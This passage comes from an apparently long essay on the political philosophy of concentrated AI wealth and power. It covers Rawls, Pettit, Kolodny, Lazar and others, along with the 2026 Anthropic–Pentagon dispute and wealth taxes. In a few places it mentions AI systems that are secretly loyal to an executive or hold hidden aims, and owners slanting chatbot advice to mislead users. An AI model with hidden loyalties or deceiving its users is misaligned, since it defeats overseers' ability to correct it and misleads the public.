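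Rawls makes one exception, which is that the political liberties must have "fair value". This means that everyone has a fair chance to hold office and influence decisions, whatever their wealth. One reason is that the political process has limited space. Ruth's holiday doesn't stop you from taking one, but if she and her friends fill the minister's diary, you can't get an appointment. Another reason is that politics sets the rules for everything else, so a society that loses fair politics probably won't keep its other fair institutions for long. Rawls suggests keeping political parties independent of large concentrations of private wealth and having the public pay much of the cost of elections.

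Ruth is therefore allowed to be rich, but not to have far more political influence than everyone else. This holds even if her taxes pay for generous benefits. *Fair Value and Ownership* (2014) explains that Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism mainly because it is not even meant to guarantee the fair value of political liberties.

Edmundson (2020), in *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?*, complains that Rawls never clearly explains why people choosing principles would insist on this guarantee. Estlund (2000) objects on more practical grounds that equal influence could lead to worse decisions. If a law equalized political influence by banning most political advertising and research, voters might be more equal but know less. This objection doesn't help Ruth much, though, because inaccurate claims can persuade about as well as accurate ones, so more persuasion need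 not mean better-informed voters.

Ingrid Robeyns doubts that any law can keep very large fortunes out of politics. In *Limitarianism* (2024), she proposes that societies aim for nobody to have more than about 10 million dollars, euros or pounds. Under that limit, Ruth would have to give up nearly everything. Robeyns argues that beyond some point, extra money adds little to its owner's life but could meet other people's urgent needs, and that it does harm when it buys political influence.

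Critics often say that a cap on wealth would discourage people from starting companies. For AI, a greater problem is that it might not reduce an owner's control. Ruth could give away her fortune, keep a share that carries votes but no profits, as Anthropic's founders have, and still decide what her systems told the public.

### Power she has not used

Philip Pettit objects to some kinds of power even when nobody uses them. Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them. If there is one, you can choose as you like only because the doorkeeper lets you. Pettit calls this domination, and it takes away a person's freedom when it affects basic liberties such as speech, association or changing jobs.

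Pettit's practical test is whether you can look other people in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere with you. The test allows some people to have private planes while others take the bus, so he has no objection to wealth as such. But he counts deception as interference. If Ruth could slant the advice people relied on in exercising their basic liberties, and no law or rival would stop her, she would dominate them.

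Ruth's ability to leave the country raises a different problem. Pettit thinks people who lose a political argument should be able to put it down to bad luck, rather than having to conclude that somebody hostile or indifferent to them controls the government. If parliament drops a bill because she might move abroad, the bill's supporters have good reason to draw that conclusion.

Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny have objected that by Pettit's standard everyone is always dominated, because your neighbours could band together and overpower you, and no government can remove that possibility. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, replies that a group dominates you only if it already has power over you and knows that it does. People who might someday join forces against you don't dominate you yet. In his example, you walk into a café full of hostile racists, who dominate you if each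 knows that the others would back him up in taunting you or ordering you out. Whether or not this reply works for crowds, it applies to Ruth, who already has her power and knows it.

A better objection is that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether it is possible. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* describes critics who hold this view. If the chance that Ruth will ever mislead you is one in a million, you have more to fear from burglars than from her. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, agree that probability matters and want institutions to make freedom from domination as probable as possible. But Pettit thinks being in someone's power is itself a reason for complaint, even when that person is very unlikely to use that power.

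### Standing as equals

Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and let people deal with each other as equals, rather than compensate people for bad luck. In *Private Government* (2017) she applied this to companies. She argued that employers govern their workers, since they give orders and punish disobedience. Many American employers can even fire people for what they say or do outside work. Anderson calls such a government private when the people under it have no say in how it runs.

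Ruth's company also governs people if it sets rules for millions of users who cannot challenge them. The usual reply is that users can leave. Anderson answers a similar point about workers by saying that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. But switching from Ruth's chatbot to a competitor's is much easier than leaving Italy. The ability to leave is a weaker defense of her influence on the government, because people who switch chatbots still live under the government's laws.

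Kolodny (2023), in *The Pecking Order*, argues that people have a claim not to stand below anyone else in a social hierarchy. Someone can stand above you by having power over you, or by having more power than you over other people. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, imagines a society without taxis in which drivers often pick up white hitchhikers but never black ones. A driver who passes a black hitchhiker doesn't seem to interfere with anyone's choice, yet white people have an advantage that black people lack. Similarly, Ruth might be unable to do anything to you directly but still have far more influence than you over the ministers who govern you both.

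Kolodny accepts many inequalities of power that are brief, limited or easy to escape, but Ruth's power is none of these. He also accepts that governments need officials with more power than other people. Wilson (2024), in a review of *The Pecking Order*, explains that for Kolodny the people must be able to choose, overrule and direct the highest officials. Citizens can't choose, overrule or direct Ruth.

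*What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (2024) asks whether Kolodny explains why hierarchy is bad in itself. Kolodny argues mainly that many beliefs people already hold, such as their objections to corruption, make sense only if hierarchy is bad. This may not persuade someone who doesn't share those beliefs. His standard for equal influence in voting is also quite easy to meet. Pettit points out that even a country with widespread gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party, might satisfy it. Kolodny's standard for informal influence, such as persuasion, is more demanding, but he concedes that it may be impossible to meet. Ruth's power is entirely informal, so Kolodny has good grounds for objecting to it but can't easily say how much less would be acceptable.

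Thomas Christiano's argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from the fact that people disagree. Their interests conflict, and everyone tends to see their own interests more clearly than other people's, often without noticing. If one person had the final say, everyone else would have to live by that person's possibly biased judgement. Christiano concludes that only giving each person an equal say treats people as equals in a way they can all recognise.

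In a 2010 essay on democracy and capital, Christiano considered owners who respond to laws they dislike by moving their investments, which can defeat a majority's decision without a vote. He argued that companies must cooperate with a democratic government's aims, even at some cost to their profits. Ruth could therefore campaign against a new tax, but she should not defeat it by threatening to leave. One could object that people also disagree about equality, so it is unclear why an equal say should be the neutral way to settle disagreements. Christiano has to show why equality, rather than another disputed value, should determine how disagreements are settled.

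### Rich people as a check on the state

Critics of private power can underestimate the danger from governments. Roman republicans called domination by the state *imperium* and domination by private parties *dominium*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Friedrich Hayek worried mainly about the state. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that a millionaire who employed him would have much less power over him than the lowest official backed by the state's force. Unlike an employer, who can dismiss you, an official may be able to put you in prison.

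Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that opposition costs money. Under full socialism, he wrote, critics of the government would have to get the government to fund their campaign against it, while under capitalism they only need to persuade a few rich people. Friedrich Engels, for example, came from a family that owned cotton mills, and he supported Karl Marx while Marx wrote against capitalists.

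Hayek and Friedman would therefore see some good in Ruth's independence. She could fund newspapers that the government disliked, or challenge an unlawful order in court, as Anthropic did in 2026.

This defence works best when there are many rich people who don't depend on each other or on the government. If one millionaire refuses to support a newspaper editor, the editor can ask another. The defence is much weaker if one company supplies half the state's revenue, because the government then has a strong reason to protect that company and might help it against critics and competitors. Hayek himself recognised an exception in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960): the owner of the only spring in an oasis could coerce people. So his argument depends a lot on whether Ruth has serious competitors.

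### Judging political systems by their results

Richard Arneson denies that anyone has a basic right to an equal say. He reasons that a vote is a small amount of power over other people, and that power over others needs a justification. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that we should choose whichever political system produces the best long-run results, including the protection of people's rights. On this view, a vote is more like a surgeon's licence, which we give surgeons for their patients' sake, than like freedom of religion.

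Arneson would allow Ruth's power only if no feasible alternative would do better. It isn't enough that her company has made the country richer, since the country might keep the company and do better still with stronger competitors, a public advice service or a different owner. An instrumental case for elections can also leave room for equality. Landa and Pevnick (2018) argue in *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* that equality can't by itself justify having elected representatives, but can give a reason to prefer systems with equal votes and equal access to office.

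People disagree about what counts as a good result, which is a problem for Arneson. Some would accept slower growth for more leisure, or less privacy for better health. Someone has to choose, and if Ruth does, she partly sets the standard by which we judge her power. Arneson can reply that some results, such as famine, are bad by almost anyone's standard. That is true, but most political disputes in rich countries are about less obvious cases.

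In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues for trying "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. For instance, people who passed a test might get extra votes, or an expert council might veto laws. Brennan thinks it is wrong to force people to obey laws chosen by ignorant voters, just as it would be wrong to jail a defendant on the verdict of jurors who had ignored the evidence. Most voters have little reason to study politics, because one vote almost never decides an election.

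Ruth's money gives her no claim to power under this argument. She would need to show that she, or the AI systems she controls, knew more about politics and used that knowledge for the public good. An AI system's ability to solve a famous mathematical problem doesn't show that it knows how much privacy people should give up for better health. Ruth would also have to explain why knowing more gives her a right to rule. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) makes this objection to rule by experts, arguing that being right doesn't make somebody the boss. Somebody would also have to write Brennan's test, and if voters prepared for it by asking Ruth's chatbot, she could influence which of them passed.

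### Lazar on algorithmic power

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, has written the most detailed account of how these questions apply to AI. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he says you have power over people if you can significantly affect how well their lives go, what options they have, or what they believe and want. He measures power by how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it covers, and how many people one person holds it over.

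AI can increase all three. A lender may hesitate to send someone to repossess a car over one missed payment, but software can switch the car off at once. As people use AI for more things, its owners can affect more of their decisions. One executive can also change what billions of people see by adjusting an algorithm. Even small effects on each person can add up to decide a close election.

Lazar asks three questions about any such power:

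- What is it for? The aims should be good ones.
- How do people use it? They should treat similar cases alike, explain their decisions, let those affected challenge them, and face removal for persistent misconduct.
- Who has it? The more important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people.

His best example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phones could use Bluetooth to record who had been near whom. These records would probably have been most useful if health officials could combine them with their own tracing, but that might have required a central database of people's contacts, which would have reduced privacy. The apps needed Google's and Apple's cooperation to work properly, and the companies chose a decentralised system that officials could not use to help their own tracers. France asked Apple to relax the restrictions that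 hindered the French centralised app, but Apple did not.

Lazar thinks the decision belonged to democratic public health authorities even if the companies were right that privacy mattered more. A good aim doesn't settle who should decide. Apple, an elected health minister and a hacker could all have chosen the same system for the same reasons, with the same effects on privacy and health, but only the minister would have had authority from the public. The minister could also have made a bad choice and still have been the right person to make it.

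Even if Ruth gave accurate advice and offered a fair appeals process, people could therefore still reasonably ask why *she* should be in charge. Lazar thinks the good she does might outweigh this objection but would not remove it.

His third question is hard to apply, because nearly every popular product affects people's options or beliefs. A spelling checker influences how millions of people write, but few would think its designers should be elected. Lazar says that authority matters more as an institution becomes more important, which seems right but doesn't tell us how important an institution must be before it needs that authority. Ruth's company is probably important enough, but a company whose chatbot has many equally good rivals might not be.

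### Wrong in itself or wrong for its effects

Two imaginary countries have the same laws and incomes, and everybody in them is equally happy and always will be. In one, citizens have an equal say. In the other, Ruth decides everything. Anyone who thinks something is wrong in Ruth's country thinks unequal power can be wrong in itself. Anderson, Kolodny, Christiano and Pettit would agree that it can, though Pettit would say that Ruth's citizens lack freedom. Arneson would see no reason to prefer either country. Robeyns, Hayek, Friedman and Brennan also rely mostly on the effects of power in the arguments above. Rawls gives both kinds of reason, because he thinks fair politics is part of treating citizens as equals and also helps to produce just laws. Nozick would first ask how Ruth got her position and whether people had agreed to it.

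The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Nobody could guarantee that Ruth and her successors would always choose as well as the voters, so people who dislike her country may not believe the guarantee and could sensibly fear bad effects. Those who object to unequal power in itself also disagree about what equality requires. Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, argues that philosophers have been too quick to assume that equality means an equal opportunity for influence. Quillette (2020) describes a less demanding idea of democracy, in which everyone has some opportunity to influence politics, even if a few people have much more. Ruth's country could meet that standard if it held elections that mattered.

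The theories also call for different facts:

| Philosopher | What they would most need to know about Ruth |
|---|---|
| Nozick | Whether her fortune involved force, theft or fraud |
| Hayek and Friedman | Whether other rich people and companies are independent of her and of the government |
| Arneson | Whether any feasible alternative would have better results in the long run |
| Brennan | Whether the people with the most influence know more and use that knowledge well |
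| Robeyns | Whether campaign and lobbying laws can contain a fortune as large as hers |
| Rawls | Whether poorer citizens have a fair chance to hold office and influence laws |
| Walzer | Whether her position gets her things that her society thinks money shouldn't buy |
| Pettit | Whether anyone could stop her from misleading or punishing people |
| Anderson and Kolodny | Whether the people she has power over can escape it or hold her to account |
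| Christiano | Whether her threat to leave changes what the government does |

The statistical dispute over whether policy follows the wishes of the rich therefore matters a lot to Rawls and Robeyns but hardly at all to Nozick. Pettit would learn more by asking who could dismiss Ruth, because a study of her past influence would miss any power she had not yet used.

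## Hard cases: benevolent owners, comfortable but powerless citizens, and the state

Few people with great power over AI claim a right to rule. They and their defenders are more likely to argue that the power is in good hands, that everyone will be rich anyway, that more competitors would make AI more dangerous, or that everybody involved agreed to the arrangement.

### Owners who give their money away

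In January 2026 Anthropic's seven founders pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Fore reports that other employees also promised shares and that the company said it would match their gifts. Dario Amodei wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help with the concentration of wealth that AI may cause. The founders' pledge was worth about $21 billion by *Forbes*' January estimates and about $118 billion at the share price of 20 November.

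Such owners might do more good with the money than a government would. Politicians spend little on foreigners or on people not yet born, who can't vote for them, while a donor can pay for malaria vaccines without worrying about the next election. And if careful people gave up their position in AI, less careful people might take it.

A pledge is only a statement of intent, however. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Larry Ellison all signed the Giving Pledge, promising to give away most of their fortunes. Critics complain that most signers have not yet given away that much, though they can still do so in their wills.

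The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large philanthropy is a form of unaccountable power, even when donors keep their promises. Voters can dismiss a minister who ruins the schools, and customers can abandon a bad shop, but nobody can dismiss a donor. Taxpayers also help to pay. If a donor gives $100 million and deducts it at a rate of 35 percent, the treasury loses $35 million in tax, but the donor alone decides how to spend the full $100 million. Reich would keep foundations because he thinks they are useful for long or risky experiments that governments and companies avoid, as long as the public can later decide whether to adopt the results.

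Americans once took this worry seriously. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation, his representatives offered to let a group of senior officials and university presidents veto its trustees. The bill still failed in the Senate. New York State chartered the foundation in 1913 without that condition.

Giving away money is also different from giving up control. Anthropic's founders could donate every dollar they own and still keep their majority of the general vote. (They would in fact keep about $4 billion each at November's price.) The pledge seriously addresses the worry about dynastic fortunes, but it doesn't change who has the power to remove whom.

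The owners' good character may not last either. People willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, though 80,000 Hours accepts that somebody might take power reluctantly, because everyone else was racing to build unsafe AI, and then use it well. Even a kind ruler, once secure, would face no consequences for setting aside other people's interests when they became inconvenient. Good intentions also don't remove moral blind spots, and the Victorians would have done great harm by making theirs permanent.

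### Rich people without power

Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery replied to Trammell and Patel that inequality would matter little in the world they describe, because if machines can make everything, everyone can be rich, and it seems odd to mind that somebody else owns more. 80,000 Hours adds that most people might live far better than the richest do today. It also suggests that a ruler certain of staying in power would have less reason to censor or torture people, since dictators do these things partly to protect themselves.

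But the same certainty would remove a reason to be generous. Amodei has suggested that companies may be able to keep paying employees long after their work has lost its economic value, and Musk talks of a "universal high income". People who live on such payments can't go on strike to keep them.

Thompson's defenders could answer that if machines make everything cheaply, keeping everyone comfortable would cost the owners almost nothing, so they would have no reason to stop. That is a good reason to think they wouldn't cut off everyone, but they could still have a reason to cut off their critics. If an owner who supports 100 million people cut off the thousand who criticise her most, the others would learn to keep quiet, even though she would save hardly any money.

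Abundance also can't increase the supply of some things. A country will still have only one president and one policy on war. If everyone becomes 100 times richer, a family with $100,000 will have $10 million, and a person with $100 billion will have $10 trillion. The family can buy better food and medicine, but if both want to influence the same election, the richer person still has a million times as much to spend.

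Some people would happily give up their say in politics for that much comfort. They would be making a reasonable choice for themselves, but it is a poor bargain if only the other side can later change the terms.

### Fewer developers in an emergency

80,000 Hours gives a fair account of the argument from emergency, which doesn't depend on anyone's generosity. A sole developer would not have to skimp on safety to stay ahead of rivals. If one country held all the power, great powers could no longer go to war with each other. And if only one organisation had AI that could help make biological weapons, far fewer people could misuse it.

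Suppose each of six developers independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 11 percent. With one developer it is 2 percent, so a monopoly removes about nine percentage points of risk. On these invented numbers, the monopoly is worth having only if it adds less than nine points of other risk, such as the remaining developer abusing its position.

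Writing for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar replies that regulation, international agreements and better alignment could reduce the same risks without a monopoly. She adds that the contest to become the only developer could be dangerous, because rivals who stood to lose everything would take bigger gambles. Some precautions also help with both concentrated power and misaligned AI. An audit that looks for hidden goals in an AI system could catch one that is secretly loyal to a chief executive, as well as one that has developed its own aims. Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether concentrated power would reduce or increase the other risks overall.

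Emergency powers also need an end date. The Roman Republic let a dictator take charge in a crisis, traditionally for no more than six months, until Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. An AI monopoly would need a similar limit, but it is hard to see who could enforce one against the only organisation with advanced AI.

A much milder version of the problem already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which made its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity work. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) calls the project a cartel and warns that the big AI companies could use talk of safety to shut out smaller competitors. It also says that waiting for Congress and federal agencies to act could turn out far worse. That may be right for a restriction that lasts a few months, but the longer the restriction lasts, the more it protects the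 company's position.

### What people agree to

AI companies can claim that people chose them, which governments usually can't. In 1748 David Hume made fun of the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who wakes up on a ship at sea and can leave only by jumping overboard. A chatbot's customers can cancel every month, so by Hume's standard an AI company has more consent from its customers than most states have from their citizens.

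But this consent is limited. As G. A. Cohen pointed out about Wilt Chamberlain's fans, customers agree only to the purchase, and people who aren't customers haven't agreed to anything.

Employees' consent is limited in the same way. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that a company's own staff, with some outside advice, mostly write the documents that set out its AI model's values. The staff agreed to work there, but most of the people affected had no part in choosing those values. Shareholders authorise directors to run a business with their money, which gives the directors duties to the shareholders but no authority over anyone else.

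Consent can therefore justify charging customers and giving orders to staff. It can't justify power over the public.

### The state and a supplier that refused

If private owners lack that authority, the obvious alternative is a government that voters can remove. But 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could stop a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to seize it. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over which of them should decide how the armed forces use AI.

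The Department of War, as the administration calls the defence department, had used a version of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February between Amodei and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude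 without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". No American company had received the designation before, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*.

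The government mainly argued that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful military operations. One official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to their limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly defends the department by arguing that commanders can't plan around a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

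Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. It also said that the government was punishing it for its opinions. It sued twice, because Hegseth had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on one designation on 27 August, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the other on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarises the second ruling. The two courts disagreed on almost everything:

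| | Judge Lin | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Risk from Claude | No greater than from any other "black box" model | "Ample support" for finding a national-security risk |
| Procedure | Anthropic had no fair chance to respond first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to object |

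Lin relied partly on evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off Claude once it is on military systems, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had several times stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both can be true, because a company that cannot switch off a model remotely can still train it to refuse before delivering it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority feared such a model might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

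On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

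### Elected authority and private refusal

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Lin wrote that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, and Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Hegseth said many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic's refusal was not really a veto, because the department could get what it wanted elsewhere.

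The refusal would have been much closer to a veto if no other company had good enough AI. Nobody elected Amodei to decide how much surveillance is too much, and Americans who disagree with his limit can't vote him out. The military may also have depended on Anthropic more than Hegseth admitted. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* cites accounts that US forces still used Claude to identify targets in Iran in March, after the ban, because it was too embedded in classified systems to remove. These accounts make the claim that Claude was a security risk harder to believe, but they support the worry about relying on one supplier.

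The government's position has weaknesses too. A promise to stick to lawful uses protects people only as well as the law does, and while Congress could update surveillance law, a defence secretary can't. Hegseth's order also went well beyond refusing to buy. Part of it would cut a company off from customers whose work has nothing to do with the military, and the authority to choose military suppliers doesn't obviously include that.

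Forcing a company to build something may also violate its freedom of speech. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, points out that Anthropic would have had to create new models willing to do the things it objected to. Özden compares this to the Supreme Court's ruling that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. The comparison works only if training a model counts as speech, which is open to dispute.

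Anthropic had itself asked for governments to have the power to block unsafe AI. In June, a government order made the company withdraw two models. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the order rushed, opaque and legally dubious, because the government used an export law to stop Americans from using an American product at home.

It is still better for an elected government to have the final say over war and surveillance, because voters can replace it and courts can overrule it. That reason is weaker where elections and courts are weak. If officials can punish any supplier that says no, they remove another party that might refuse an order, at a time when machines are beginning to replace the soldiers and clerks who could also refuse.

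### What people with such power owe the rest of us

Executives and engineers already have some of this power, whether or not they should. Their least demanding duty is disclosure. Lawfare notes that Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec", both describing how their models should behave. These documents are useful, but they wouldn't reveal changes to a chatbot's standing instructions like those xAI made to Grok's. A company that took disclosure seriously would publish such changes as it made them and volunteer awkward facts. Anthropic disclosed the limits on its political donation only after a publication asked.

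Judges step aside from cases involving companies in which they own shares, and AI executives who advise governments could do the same. Musk instead oversaw cuts at agencies that regulated his companies. Executives could answer questions and then leave before the decision, which would address the usual objection to recusal, that they know the most about AI. Their products are harder to exclude, but a ministry deciding whether to break up an AI company should at least not ask that company's chatbot for advice.

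Accepting removal is a greater sacrifice. Founders who plan to use their power well can argue that impatient investors might replace them with someone worse. That risk justifies choosing carefully who can dismiss them, but it doesn't justify making dismissal impossible. Founders would also need to give someone this power before a crisis, and not use their employees' loyalty to take it back afterwards.

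An employee's last duty may be to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who care about safety to quit. Talented employees help a company move faster and improve its reputation. Many also own shares in it, which gives them a reason to convince themselves that staying is right.

If a company has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom worry about safety, and all 50 leave, it loses 5 percent of its staff and all its internal critics. People inside can notice problems, refuse to take part and warn the public. Their complaints also carry more weight if they might leave, as the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023, they got their chief executive back within days.

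That threat will weaken as AI does more of the companies' work. Employees who stay so that they can object when it matters should decide now what would make them leave, and tell someone who doesn't own shares in the company.

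## Remedies: ways to spread wealth and power, and their record

Most proposals for preventing an AI plutocracy rely on laws, contracts or the design of the AI systems, because a founder can break a pledge. Some are meant to keep wealth from concentrating in a few hands. Others would allow large fortunes but are meant to stop the rich from buying policy, or to ensure that powerful people can still lose their power.

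### Taxing the owners of machines

Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital, with much higher rates on larger fortunes. They think redistribution would be easier in an automated economy, as long as democracy lasted, because the government would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard. They would tax big inheritances most heavily. People tend to care less about their heirs' money than about their own, and around half of what they leave is money they didn't live to spend, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than a tax on the living would. Taxing land and minerals would do even less harm, but these earn only about 5 percent of income, too little for such a tax to hold inequality down.

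Albrecht objects that savers can escape even a global tax by saving less. Suppose they insist on earning 3 percent after tax. If the government takes half the return, a machine must earn 6 percent before tax, and nobody builds the machines that would have earned between 3 and 6 percent. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

The CES example can show how much this matters. In the version where machines lose 27 percent of their value each year and accumulation eventually stops, a 50 percent tax has these long-run effects:

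| Per worker | No tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.94 | 1.99 |
| Wages | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Owners' income after tax and replacing machines | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 0.06 |

Even if workers received all the revenue, they would end up slightly poorer than before, so Albrecht is right about this case. But the owners' fortunes would shrink by a third, which may be worth the loss to workers if the aim is to limit the owners' power.

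In the version where machines depreciate by only 7 percent a year, one more machine always earns at least 9 percent after depreciation. The tax leaves 4.5 percent, more than savers require to keep saving, so it slows accumulation but never stops it. Trammell and Patel are describing this kind of economy, and they accept slower growth in order to limit inequality.

### Capital flight

The tax would have to be global because owners can invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, the first of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment into the second country, it will have twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade at a 5 percent return, or after a year at a 100 percent return. Robot factories that needed no local workers could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters. A tax haven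 that attracted enough of them might become too powerful for other countries to punish.

Europe's experience with wealth taxes is discouraging. Twelve European countries taxed individuals' wealth in 1990, and only Spain, Norway and Switzerland still do, according to the Scottish Government's *Wealth taxation in Scotland*. An EU study found that the wealth taxes it examined never raised a large share of revenue, according to the Brussels Times' *Wealth taxes face design flaws, compliance gaps, EU study finds*. It also found only limited evidence on whether such taxes make the very richest move abroad.

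The best evidence on emigration comes from Sweden and Denmark. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) estimates that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent in the long run. When a business owner left Sweden, employment in the owner's firms fell by a third, but other Swedish firms acquired 45 percent of the businesses that closed, so the effect on the whole economy was small.

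The effect on revenue was larger. For every extra dollar the tax should have raised, the government lost 22 cents because people moved and 54 cents because they saved less, avoided the tax or evaded it, which left about 24 cents. Most of the loss would have occurred even if nobody had been able to leave. Sweden also exempted stakes of more than 25 percent in privately held businesses, so the tax missed the kind of fortune that the founder of an unlisted AI company has.

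Norway's rich reacted more strongly. In 2022 the government raised the top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 percent and taxed dividends more heavily. In *Curbing Tax Flight?* (2025), Blandhol found that among households worth over 100 million kroner, or about $10 million, the share emigrating rose from 0.2 percent to more than 2 percent that year. In Blandhol's model, wealth tax revenue eventually falls by more than 80 percent. That forecast depends on people continuing to leave, and some of the 2022 emigrants may only have left earlier than planned. The 2022 emigrants had paid just 2.3 percent of wealth tax revenue the year before. In the model, charging owners 1 percent of their firm's market value when they emigrate reduces emigration.

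The United States could enforce a wealth tax better than Norway can, because it taxes its citizens wherever they live and charges an exit tax to many rich people who renounce their citizenship. A single state can't do this, so a Californian could avoid a state wealth tax by moving to Nevada.

### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of billionaires, by 52.8 percent to 47.2 (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters. The health workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, so opponents spent about 38 cents for every $100 of tax at stake. On a fortune the size of Sergey Brin's, $225 billion, the tax would have been about $11 billion.

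*California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires also put their own measure on the ballot. The measure, Proposition 42, bans future state taxes on financial assets, and it passed narrowly. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) explains that legislators can't override the ban, though voters can repeal it at a later election. This makes the ban a mild form of entrenchment. The union plans to try again in 2028.

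Campaign spending probably wasn't the only reason for the defeat. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's main teachers' union opposed the tax, and many voters may have believed the warning that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax payments. On the same day, Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, Washington's voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on income over $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted a graduated income tax. Campaigns in Washington and Colorado involved far less money. Voters seem willing to tax the rich, but it is unclear from the 2026 results whether they objected to taxing wealth or were swayed by the $378 million in campaign spending.

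### Public ownership

A government can also take shares instead of cash. Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests entirely abroad, and it aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund each year. The fund owns more than 1 percent of Nvidia. Alaska, which also has an oil fund, has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, although more people worked part-time.

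Alaska's dividend is not guaranteed. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half, to $1,022, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that it must compete with other spending in each budget. Alaskans can vote out politicians who cut the dividend, but people living on payments from a government they couldn't remove would not have that remedy.

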